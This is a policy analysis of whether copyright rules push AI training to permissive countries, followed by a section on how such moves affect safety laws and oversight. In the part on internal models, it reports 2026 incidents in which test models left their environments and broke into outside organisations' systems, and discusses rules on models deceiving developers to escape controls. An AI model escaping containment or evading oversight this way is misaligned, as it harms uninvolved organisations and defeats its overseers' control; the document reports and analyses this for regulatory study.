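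The lack of known cases of AI training moving abroad because of copyright is limited evidence that copyright has no effect on where training happens. Developers seldom say where they train, and small finetuning jobs leave no public trace. The American companies that Sag expected to move have so far been able to rely on fair use at home, so they have had little reason to leave.

### What the cross-country studies measure

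The UK government's assessment cites three comparisons that link lenient copyright to more technology investment or innovation. None of them counts training runs.

The oldest study, Michael Palmedo's *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector* (2017), predates generative AI. Palmedo compared the research spending of companies that make computers, phones, chips and other electronics from 2000 to 2014. Seven countries had fair use: the United States, the Philippines, Singapore, Israel, Taiwan, Malaysia and South Korea. He controlled for each firm's sales and number of employees, for national income, and for fixed differences between countries and years. He estimated that a firm would spend 5.25 percent more on research if its country adopted fair use, or 6.16 percent more when he left out American firms.

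Because he removed fixed differences between countries, his estimate rests on the countries that changed their law during those years. The United States had fair use throughout, so it doesn't contribute directly to the comparison. Singapore adopted fair use in 2006, and Israel, South Korea and Malaysia had followed by 2012. With so few countries changing their law, anything else that raised research spending in one of them afterwards, such as a boom in smartphone research at Samsung, could look like an effect of fair use.

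Palmedo's reasoning was also about consumers, who he argued want more devices when fair use lets them record and store films and music. That has no clear bearing on where a company would train a language model. He also assigned each firm to its home country, regardless of where its laboratories were. His second test, on American patents granted to firms in other countries, gave a positive result significant only at the weaker 90 percent level. *The User Rights Database* (2018), a follow-up from PIJIP, his research group at American University, also found more research spending by technology firms under more open copyright rules, across twelve countries.

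The second comparison does concern AI. *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Lausanne economist Christian Peukert (not the legal scholar Alexander Peukert), sorts countries by how broad their copyright exceptions are. It measures innovation by research publications, work on open-source AI projects, patent filings and new AI ventures. In a summary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Peukert reports that permissive countries produce 38 percent more AI patents and 32 percent more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones, after controlling for income, population and research spending.

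These large differences may well reflect a real effect of copyright. But his restrictive group includes most of South America, which differs from the United States and Japan in much more than copyright and income. Governments may also loosen copyright because they already have a strong technology industry that asks for it. Researchers on pollution havens faced a similar problem, but theirs hid the effect of strict rules, whereas this one would exaggerate the effect of lenient ones. Patents and new companies are also weak evidence of where training happens, since a start-up in Tokyo can build its product on a model trained in Iowa.

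Researchers disagree about which countries are lenient. Peukert counts Britain as permissive, along with the United States and Japan, although British law forbids unlicensed commercial training. British patents and start-ups therefore count in his results as evidence for lenient copyright, while British campaigners cite those results to argue for changing that law. Palmedo put Japan among the countries without fair use because it has a specific exception for data analysis instead of a general one. He counted Malaysia as a fair-use country, while Douzenis treats it as uncertain or restrictive.

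The third comparison comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. The UK government says it shows that countries with flexible copyright have more intensive AI investment than similarly developed countries with stricter rules, but warns that this doesn't imply causation. CEPA's *Europe’s Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions* makes a similar argument using private AI investment in 2024, which was over €101 billion in the United States and €18 billion in Europe. American technology companies were raising far more money than European ones long before anyone trained a model on the web, so copyright can hardly explain most of that gap.

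The consultancy Oxford Economics rated seven Asia-Pacific countries on their copyright law and their performance in AI research, infrastructure, readiness and adoption. Singapore has the clearest and most flexible law and does well in all four areas. Australia has the least flexible law and a modest record in frontier research. Japan does well in research and patents, but Vasilis Douzenis, who worked on the study, says its experience shows that favourable copyright law can't make up for every other weakness. A comparison of seven countries can't separate the effect of Singapore's copyright law from the effects of its wealth, universities and infrastructure. The study also isn't fully independent of Peukert's, because it cites his figures of 38 and 32 percent as supporting evidence.

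### Forecasts that technology companies paid for

Some of the most quoted numbers are forecasts of what a country would lose by keeping strict rules. CCIA commissioned Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which concludes that Britain could lose 17 to 38 percent of its AI investment for 2025 without an exception for commercial text and data mining. The calculation is short:

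- With an exception, British investment that depends on data mining would be $320 billion × 67.5% × 2% = $4.3 billion.
- Without one, it would either stay at its 2024 level of $3.2 billion or fall by 40 percent to $1.9 billion.

Worldwide AI investment is expected to be $320 billion, and Britain usually gets 2 percent of it. In a poll, 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI industry estimated that 67.5 percent of the work relied on public data that copyright might protect, and that 40 percent would stay in Britain if companies couldn't train on such data without legal risk. Many of them would benefit from a copyright exception.

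Britain already had its 2 percent share without an exception for commercial use. The model assumes that Britain would keep that share only if the law changed, so the predicted loss comes from that assumption. Europe Economics replies that some investors may have come because they expected an exception and would leave if ministers ruled it out. That could be true, but the report offers no evidence of such investors. To check its result, Europe Economics scaled up earlier estimates of how copyright rulings affected investment in cloud computing. The figure based on an American ruling was similar, while the one based on French and German rulings was $575 million, about half the low end of the report's range. Both checks multiplied the original estimate by more than eight to allow for growth and then by five to convert venture capital into total investment, so they can't confirm much.

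The largest estimates come from *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Biga estimates that an unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's output by 2035, and that keeping the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of this, compared with requiring developers to get permission first. Biga also warns that strict rules will drive companies to more permissive countries, because technology capital is highly mobile.

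Gains that large would have to come mostly from people using AI across the economy. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), which CCIA Europe and Google commissioned, also uses €1.2 trillion, as its figure for the EU's yearly gain from adopting generative AI. Europeans can adopt models that American companies train in America, so Europe would lose the gain only if strict rules made models worse or kept them off the European market. Moving a training run from Frankfurt to Virginia would do neither. Biga's estimate also assumes that a permission rule would substantially slow AI development. It is uncertain how much a few strict countries could slow it while the United States and China carry on.

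Copyright owners have paid for or promoted rebuttals. *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026), from Copyright Agency, an Australian organisation that collects licence fees for authors and publishers, summarises a review of three reports by supporters of a British exception. The review's first objection is that the reports treat copyright as the main limit on AI growth, when skills, computing capacity, energy and land are also scarce. Its second is that they ignore the cost to creative industries and the growing market for licences. It also says they show no market failure that would justify changing the law. The review came out in March 2026, six months before Biga's brief. Biga acknowledges that creators lose something under lenient rules, so the second objection applies less to him. The first is strong against any forecast that leaves out electricity and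 chips.

### What governments have done since 2024

Companies' threats to leave have swayed legislators on company law. Delaware changed its rules after a few companies left, and France and Germany cut the cost of starting a company. AI developers have had less success using such threats to change copyright law.

| Place | Step | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2024 guidance that some finetuning may fall outside the exception | Slightly stricter |
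| Hong Kong | 2024 proposal for an exception with an opt-out | Looser if it becomes law |
| EU | Since August 2025, a duty to respect opt-outs for models sold there | Stricter |
| Australia | October 2025 refusal to create an exception | Still strict |
| India | December 2025 committee proposal for compulsory licences | No permission needed, but royalties due |
| United Kingdom | March 2026 withdrawal of support for an opt-out exception | Still strict |
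| United States | September 2026 appeal ruling against ROSS | Stricter for products that compete with the works they copied |

Britain's retreat was the most striking, since ministers had begun by favouring an exception. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that their consultation drew more than 11,500 responses and intense criticism of the preferred option. Akritidou, writing for a picture agencies' association in *Copyright exceptions fall short in the AI age*, says the exception is now "off the table". The government says only that it won't change copyright law until it is confident that a reform would meet its aims for both industries.

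Australia has ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, and Akritidou reports that it is considering a paid collective licence instead. An Indian committee has proposed letting developers train on any work they have lawfully obtained. Owners could not refuse but would receive royalties. In 2025, Swiss members of parliament were considering a motion for AI rules in the copyright act, according to Legalis' *Workshop Report CIPCO IPI Workshop 2025 AI and Dataflows*. The Copyright Alliance lists South Korea and Thailand among the places that have considered or adopted reforms, but Rosati notes that most countries have passed no new law.

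These decisions are relevant to Sag and Yu's claim of a "race to the middle", in which countries settle on allowing some unlicensed training but not all. Sag and Yu also attribute this convergence to competition in AI itself and to the principle that copyright protects an author's expression of an idea but not the idea. They wrote that hesitant countries had several legal models to copy and "little reason for hesitation".

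The middle is defined so broadly that few countries fall outside it. Even Britain allows unlicensed copying for non-commercial research, so it already allows some unlicensed training. A stricter test of convergence is whether permissive countries are tightening their rules while strict ones loosen theirs. Japan has tightened slightly, and American fair use looks less secure than it did in 2025, but Australia and Britain declined to loosen their rules when they had the chance. CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026) still describes a fragmented world, with Japan, Singapore, Israel and the EU on the permissive side and Britain, Australia and India leaning restrictive.

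Countries may instead be converging on making developers pay to train on copyrighted work. India's royalties and Australia's collective licence would let developers train without negotiating with each owner, as Singapore does, but would charge them for the use. Peukert also recommends compulsory licences, because he expects creators to publish less if they earn nothing from training. Sag and Yu warned that licensing deals and lawsuits could upset the balance they described, and so far both have pushed towards payment.

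Britain also had more to lose than Delaware, which had no large local industry at risk when it rewrote its law to keep companies. Britain's creative industries produce £146 billion a year. Software, including many AI firms, accounts for £62 billion of that, but the rest is still seven times the size of the AI sector. British ministers also had reason to doubt how much training an exception would bring. According to their assessment, getting a frontier model trained in Britain would also require removing other significant barriers, such as energy costs, and an exception would attract more developers if courts elsewhere, particularly in America, forced them to buy licences.

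## What the record predicts for AI training

Most factories stayed where the rules were strict. Companies changed where they were registered but moved little else, while shipowners put most of the world's tonnage under foreign flags. An AI developer's choice depends, as theirs did, on how much it would save, how hard it would be to move, and whether its customers are in strict countries. It also depends on its home government, since a developer has no need to leave a country that is about to loosen its law.

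| | Saving from laxer law | Physical relocation | Legal relocation | Dependence on strict markets | Does the home state loosen its law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Small, 1–2% of sales even in the dirtiest industries | Slow and expensive | No use, because the rules follow the site | Often large, but few countries charge at the border | Seldom, though some give relief such as free carbon allowances |
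| Company registrations | Around 1% of share value at best; more for tiny firms avoiding minimum capital | Not needed | A vote and some paperwork | Almost none, since other states accept the registration | Often, as in France, Germany and Delaware |
| Ships | Large, mostly crew wages | Not needed | A fee and some paperwork | Large for owners who trade with Europe | Often, by opening a second register |
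| AI training | Small under present US law, perhaps billions a year if fair use fails | Hours for data and weights, years for large clusters | Almost no use | Large for companies that sell worldwide, none for some others | Divided |

Norway is an example of a second register. In 1987 it opened one on which owners could hire foreign crews at foreign wages.

Japan and Singapore loosened their copyright law partly to attract AI work. CEPA quotes a Japanese government report that the reform answered industry's "expectations for new innovations", and a Singaporean minister who linked his country's exception to growing its AI sector. Australia refused an exception even though the law firm Mallesons calls Japan and Singapore Australia's direct competitors for AI workloads. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) reports that the US government sided with developers in court, urging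 a judge to reject broad theories of liability for training and arguing that restrictions could let China overtake the United States.

### Where the comparisons fail

A finished model can be copied and sold anywhere without shipping, so one training site can serve the whole world, whereas freight costs kept many factories near their customers. A steel company can move a tenth of its production abroad as a trial, but a developer with one main model trains it either at home or abroad, so relocation would probably come in a few large steps.

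The comparison with companies fails because where a company is registered doesn't decide which copyright law applies. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware but has its main office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public.

Ships are subject to a common standard, but AI models are not. Port inspectors in Rotterdam apply conventions that Panama has also ratified, whereas the copyright treaties let each country write its own exceptions. A strict country that acts against foreign training therefore imposes its own choice on others. Rättzén warns that developers could face conflicting laws for the same training run if other governments copy the EU, and reports that Brazil has said it intends to do so.

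### What a frontier developer would save and lose

Moving a single training run would be fairly cheap. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. But the final run is only a small part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs for models it released. Much of the rest went on experiments, many of which presumably used the same text.

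Those experiments matter because American law sets statutory damages per work, however many copies the developer made. One experiment in Texas on an unlicensed book can lead to the same damages for that book as the final run would. A developer that wants to escape American copyright law therefore has to move every run that uses unlicensed works.

Suppose this takes one gigawatt of computing, about three times what xAI's Memphis cluster needed in early 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

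Anthropic has published the most useful revenue figures. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), or about $67 billion a year at that rate. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States (Eastmoney, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). Computing for research and customers together took 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so it is reasonable to assume that about half of revenue is left after paying to serve customers.

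The table is for an imaginary American developer of that size. Several of the figures are guesses, and the last column says which.

| Item | Yearly amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages under present law | $0.15 billion | Assumes 500,000 registered books a year, a 10% chance of losing, and $3,000 a book as in the Anthropic settlement |
| Licence bill if training needs permission | $6 billion | A hundred owners each charging what Google reportedly pays Reddit |
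| Dearer electricity abroad | $0.9 billion | Assumes 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour for one gigawatt |
| Computing left idle at home | $0 to $7.6 billion | Epoch AI's $38 billion spread over an assumed five years; nothing if the developer uses the machines to serve customers |
| Profit from American customers, before research costs | $22 billion | Two thirds of revenue, half of it left after serving costs |
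| Profit from EU customers, before research costs | $4 billion | Assumes that the EU provides 12% of revenue |

Under present law the developer stays, because moving would add $900 million to its power costs to avoid $150 million in expected damages. It stays even if it can reuse every machine it leaves behind. With a 10 percent chance of losing in court, moving would make financial sense only if damages reached about $18,000 a book, six times what Anthropic paid.

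If training needed permission, the developer would gain $5.1 billion a year by leaving, since it would save $6 billion and pay $0.9 billion. This result depends most on the licence bill, which is also the least certain figure. At $3,000 per book-length of text, the bill would be $350 billion, and any developer would leave or stop using the material. A collective licence at $800 million would keep the developer at home.

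Even with a $6 billion licence bill, the gain disappears if about two thirds of the home capacity stands idle, or if the chance of losing the American market is more than about 23 percent. The market could be lost because the United States, like Britain, bars importing infringing copies, though the bar would apply to a model only if its weights count as a copy.

The estimate also leaves out delay, which may cost more than anything in the table. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If waiting for a foreign power connection delayed a developer's next model by a year, its customers could download a better one for free. Moving therefore makes sense only if the foreign site would be ready about as soon as a domestic one.

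### If the law stays as it is

Very little AI training would move to countries with more permissive copyright law. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), from a newsletter on AI lawsuits, reports that Anthropic tells investors two things: courts in the United States and elsewhere have not authoritatively resolved how copyright applies to training, and it believes in good faith that its conduct is fair use. Companies can operate under this kind of uncertainty for years, and the cheapest precaution is to buy books instead of downloading them from pirate sites.

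Some data collection might move abroad, but training on that data in the United States would still depend on fair use. Developers in Britain have more reason to move, but the frontier developers there already train elsewhere.

The next big test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, which CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) calls the latest and most important chance to resolve the question. Until a higher court decides, there is perhaps a 95 percent chance that none of the largest American developers moves its main training abroad because of copyright. This percentage and the ones below are judgements, not results of the calculation. The evidence is better for this case than for the others, because developers have been in roughly this situation since 2023 and nobody has documented such a move.

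### If American courts finally rule against training

A final US ruling that training generative models is not fair use would make it pointless for AI companies to move only data collection abroad, because the dataset would infringe as soon as it entered the United States. They would have to move training too, including experiments, but their engineers, headquarters and the servers that run models for customers could stay.

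Most developers would probably sign licences and drop the works that cost too much before moving any chips. They might then rent available computing capacity in Japan and place some of their next large sites there. They would keep using their existing American clusters to serve customers or train on licensed material. After three years, perhaps a tenth of the frontier training that would otherwise have taken place in the United States would have moved abroad, though the share could easily be zero or a third.

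The main reason to expect so little is that the American government would probably respond. Sag told the White House that if courts rejected fair use for training, the government "must be ready to act". Congress could pass an exception or a compulsory licence before new data centres abroad were ready. Congress is often slower, and authors, publishers and film studios would fight either measure hard. But developers making a ten-year investment abroad would have to consider that Congress might soon remove the reason for it.

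There is about a 75 percent chance that less than a quarter of frontier training will leave within three years. The record doesn't justify much more confidence than that. The closest case is American battery recycling, but Mexico already had the plants to take that work, whereas Japan doesn't yet have many clusters of the size a frontier developer needs.

### If the EU enforces its rules on models trained abroad

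Suppose the European Commission requires every model sold in the EU to have respected European opt-outs, wherever the developer trained it. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) already describes the EU's opt-out system as reaching outside the EU, though Poesen and Quintais read the AI Act more narrowly.

An American developer would gain nothing by moving from Texas to Osaka, because both are outside the EU. It would choose between obeying the opt-outs, training a separate European model, and leaving the EU market. If the opt-outs cost it $1 billion a year in licences and worse data, it would obey, since it earns $4 billion a year in the EU. If the cost rose above $4 billion, it would leave or sell a weaker model there. The maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be about $2 billion, so a developer facing a $3 billion cost might prefer to pay the fine if the Commission never used its power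 to take the model off the market.

Enforcement would make permissive countries less attractive to any company that sells in Europe. It might also remove a small disadvantage of training inside the EU, but Europe would still be short of power and chips. There is about a 90 percent chance that no computation would move. Data collection would change, because crawlers everywhere would obey European opt-outs.

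It is much less certain that enforcement on this scale will happen. Patent treaties already let a country act against a product made abroad using a process patented at home, and Rättzén thinks governments should revise the copyright treaties along the same lines. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes Baroness Kidron's proposed amendment to a 2025 British data bill. The amendment would have made models marketed in Britain comply with British copyright law, including during training, but Parliament did not adopt it.

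### If the developer sells nothing in strict countries

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on computing for research over a year, according to Denain and Wu, and rented all of it from cloud companies. For a developer of that size in a country with strict copyright law, with all its customers elsewhere, one licence at the price Google reportedly pays Reddit would cost more than 40 percent of its computing budget. If renting chips abroad cost 20 percent more, moving would add $28 million a year, less than half the price of that licence.

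Such a developer has no revenue in strict countries to lose. It could move its data collection and computation within months, once it found chips to rent. It might move its legal seat too, which would make it harder to collect damages awarded by a strict country's courts. It wouldn't face suits like GEMA's over a chatbot's answers, because its chatbot has no users in strict countries.

Releasing a model's weights weakens control at the border even further, because the developer can earn its money from customers in Asia while people in Paris download the model for free. Among AI cases, this is the closest to the tankers that stopped needing European ports.

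The direction of this forecast is fairly secure, but it may apply to few developers. Many start-ups build on someone else's model, so they copy little. Others may stay where they are and hope that nobody sues them, although ROSS was sued despite being small. There is perhaps a 65 percent chance that a few small developers will move for copyright reasons in the next three years, but their combined computing is very unlikely to be a noticeable share of the world's.

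### Sudden damages, rented chips and five large firms

A company can predict its yearly pollution costs, but copyright damages can be enormous and come all at once. For the books in the Anthropic settlement, the legal maximum was about $72 billion, more than half of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company now has on hand, while the $1.5 billion it paid is about 1 percent of that total. A company that fears the maximum might pay far more than the expected damages to avoid it, and the studies of factories can't show how much more. A 1.2 percent yearly chance of paying the maximum would justify the extra $900 million for power.

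Sudden legal losses have made companies leave before. Tesla changed its state of incorporation within months of the ruling on Elon Musk's pay. But that move needed only a shareholder vote, while moving a gigawatt of computing takes years. Moving also leaves the developer liable for its past copying, which copyright owners are likely to sue over first. A sudden loss in court is therefore more likely to make developers decide quickly where to build next than to make them abandon their present sites.

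Rented computing makes moving cheap for a company like MiniMax, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so there is a lot to rent. Frontier developers rent too, but on very different terms. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters' figures from a draft of Anthropic's share filing, which show that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six suppliers over a decade. About 80 percent of that either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of how much computing Anthropic used. By October, Mowshowitz put its commitments at roughly $800 billion.

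Those contracts tie Anthropic's training to the United States less than they appear to, because Anthropic could use the American machines to serve customers and train elsewhere. Its computing costs are also growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so most of the computing it uses next year will be new. The stronger constraint is that few places outside the United States have a large cluster to rent, and this would weaken if Japan or the Gulf states built several.

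Averages over thousands of factories are also a poor guide to what a handful of firms will do. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Musk's AI company. A decision by one of them could move a fifth of frontier training, depending on the firm's size, much as SpaceX alone sharply reduced Delaware's share of new listings by value.

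All five belong to American companies that need the same chips, power and export permissions, so they would probably act alike. Most likely, either none will move or several will, and a forecast of "a tenth" averages those two outcomes. The companies' threats to move don't help predict which will happen. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI telling the British government that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models", and treats such warnings sceptically. A better signal would be a frontier developer signing a long contract for a large cluster in Japan when it could have had the same power sooner in Texas.

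## What a move would do to safety oversight

If a frontier developer signed a contract for a large cluster in Japan, the move could weaken safety oversight as well as hurt copyright owners. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable models because of the harm they might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Officials who supervise a company in San Francisco could find it harder to learn what happens on its machines in Osaka.

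How much harder a move would make safety oversight depends on what brings a developer under each safety law. Copyright law applies where the copying happens. Safety laws mostly depend on where the company or its customers are, so a developer that moved its training to escape copyright would still be under nearly all of them.

### What each safety law attaches to

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Like the duty to have a copyright policy, these rules apply to companies anywhere in the world that offer such models in the EU.

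*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is not limited to models made or sold in California. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

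New York's RAISE Act takes most of its wording from California's law. But *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which set its final terms, limits it to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that this limit may help the law survive court challenges. American judges restrict how far a state can regulate business outside its borders, and California's law is more exposed to such a challenge. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

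Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the safety frameworks start in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Government testing of AI models depends on the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test new models for dangerous abilities, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release.

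| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Model trained abroad, sold at home and in the EU | Model never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Offering the model in the EU | Applies | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | Computing used in training, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Applies | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has some link to New York | Applies | Only if the developer builds or runs it partly in New York |
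| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds; a duty to register if the developer is active in Illinois | Applies | Probably applies, though less clearly if the company does nothing in Illinois |
| Testing by government institutes | The developer's agreement | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |

Where computation takes place matters only under the New York and Illinois laws, and there it is one of several connections, any of which is enough for the law to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. The firm cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

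### Pretraining in Osaka, headquarters in San Francisco

Suppose a San Francisco developer with several billion dollars of revenue wants to benefit from Japanese copyright law. It rents a cluster near Osaka for *pretraining*, the first long round of training on web text. It then moves the weights to a data centre in Oregon, where its engineers finetune and test the model, use it in their own research for some months, and then release it worldwide.

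California's law applies from the day the run begins, wherever the chips are, because its threshold is a number of operations. The company has to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and it now has to protect them in two countries. If the company means to sell the model in the EU, the European Commission would regard it as subject to EU rules too. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

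Suppose thieves copy a partly trained model's weights from a server in Osaka. Californian law requires the company to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, and New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the company would not otherwise have to report it in any of the three states. The same would be true if the server were in Oregon. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, by contrast, have promised to report cyber incidents.

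Once the weights reach Oregon and staff start using the model, the company has to send California a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of internal use. It does this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. When the company releases the model, it publishes a report on the model's risks, and New York's law applies in full. From 2028, an auditor checks each year whether the company has followed its framework.

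The Illinois auditor could also ask about training in Osaka. Under a version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) from before the governor signed it, the developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, so at worst the auditor would have to travel.

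So the framework, the incident reports and the audit all continue after the move, but officials are less able to find out what the company doesn't volunteer.

A move would most clearly weaken site inspection, although the loss is smaller than it sounds. None of the three state laws gives officials a right to enter a data centre, so moving would not end any routine inspections. But American police with a warrant can search a building in Texas, and they would need help from the Japanese authorities to search one in Osaka. American courts can generally order a company to produce records that it controls abroad, so they could still obtain the training logs as long as the company's headquarters stayed within their reach. Records that belong to a Japanese landlord would be harder to get. Those might show who entered the building and how much power the cluster drew, and power use is one of the few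 ways an outsider can check whether the company trained more than it declared.

Whistleblowers could lose more from a move. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, if the employee's job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Safety staff who remain in San Francisco would keep this protection, but those who transfer to a Japanese subsidiary may not, since American employment laws usually don't apply abroad. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees outside the safety team who report that their employer is breaking the law, but a technician in Osaka probably couldn't rely on it. Japan's own whistleblower law covers only breaches of listed Japanese laws, which don't include ignoring a Californian safety framework. New York's law has no whistleblower protection to lose, because legislators dropped it,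 along with audits, from the final version.

These losses are modest because only the machines have moved. If the safety team and headquarters moved too, SB 53 would still cover the company, but California would have little way to enforce it except through the company's business with Americans.

### Models that nobody outside the company uses

A market-access rule can't easily apply to a model that never goes on sale. Developers use their newest models internally for research and coding, often well before releasing them, and a company could keep its strongest model in-house permanently.

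A model kept for internal use can still harm outsiders. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left their test environments, or went beyond the limits of the test, and got into the computer systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's own report on its incident found that a research model for internal use only had played the broadest confirmed role.

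The EU is now finding out whether its law covers this. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the EU's AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies questions. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations may open that month or in January.

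The companies' best defence is an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

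In reply, the Commission maintains that the duties start with pretraining, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that wording fits a company that tries out a product on the public better than one whose test escapes by accident, so it may not help the Commission much. The Act's recitals help it more, because they excuse models that a company uses purely for internal processes only if the use doesn't affect people's rights, and a break-in at another company plausibly does. Stanciuc adds that officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

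The Commission's case is probably strongest when the tested model is an early version of one that the developer sells in Europe, since the product's risk assessment should have covered that testing. It is weakest for a research model that the developer never meant to sell, and a model of that kind played the largest part in OpenAI's incident. Andrš argues that even such a model may fall under the Act.

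California's SB 53 fills part of this gap, because it doesn't depend on a sale. It requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model will get round the company's oversight during internal use. But its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing like $1 billion of damage, which leaves only one category that could apply. That category covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls, but excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. Developers therefore probably didn't have to report any of the incidents to California under the law.

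A wider rule doesn't guarantee a report either. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act about an incident in May in which its models left their test environment. OpenAI sells in Europe and has signed the code of practice, so the failure had nothing to do with where it trains.

A move abroad would matter more if the internal work went with it. A company that trained a model in Osaka and used it only there, with a local research team, would be outside New York's law. Europe's claim to jurisdiction would be doubtful, and California would have to rely on quarterly summaries about a site it couldn't inspect.

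Victims of a break-in are in a better position than authors. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, the law of the country where the harm occurs ordinarily applies, so a French company whose systems a model had entered could generally sue under French law, wherever the model ran, though winning might be harder. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should pay for harm done during testing, since the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Gori points out that under Europe's product liability rules a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. It is unsettled whether that should excuse a developer whose test environment failed to contain a model.

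### Lenient on copyright, active on safety

Lenient copyright law need not come with lax safety policy. Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave a university research centre the same role that year. Both joined the international network of such institutes when it formed in November 2024. Early in 2025 they published a joint exercise that tested models in ten languages to see whether safeguards hold up outside English.

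A government may also have separate reasons for its copyright and safety policies. Japan loosened its copyright law years before anyone worried that chatbots might help people make biological weapons, and that choice doesn't commit it to ignoring such dangers. Britain has a strict copyright law and one of the best-known AI testing institutes. The institute has examined leading models trained abroad, so testing seems to depend little on having the chips nearby.

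A developer that moved to Osaka might come under more supervision, because a second government could then inspect its premises. But neither Japan nor Singapore has so far placed binding duties like the EU's or California's on frontier developers. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. Both countries' AI safety institutes know how to test models but depend on developers for access.

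Safety would suffer more if copyright law drove training to a country that has no testing institute and poor relations with the developer's home government. An American company is unlikely to make such a move, because the US government would have to approve sending the chips there. A developer that already trains on rented chips in any country that will accept it has more choice of location.

### Whether countries will compete with lax safety rules

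The warning about copyright havens has a counterpart in safety law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade the rules or leave the market. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce harder, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company is more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when it fears that evasion will bring tougher rules later.

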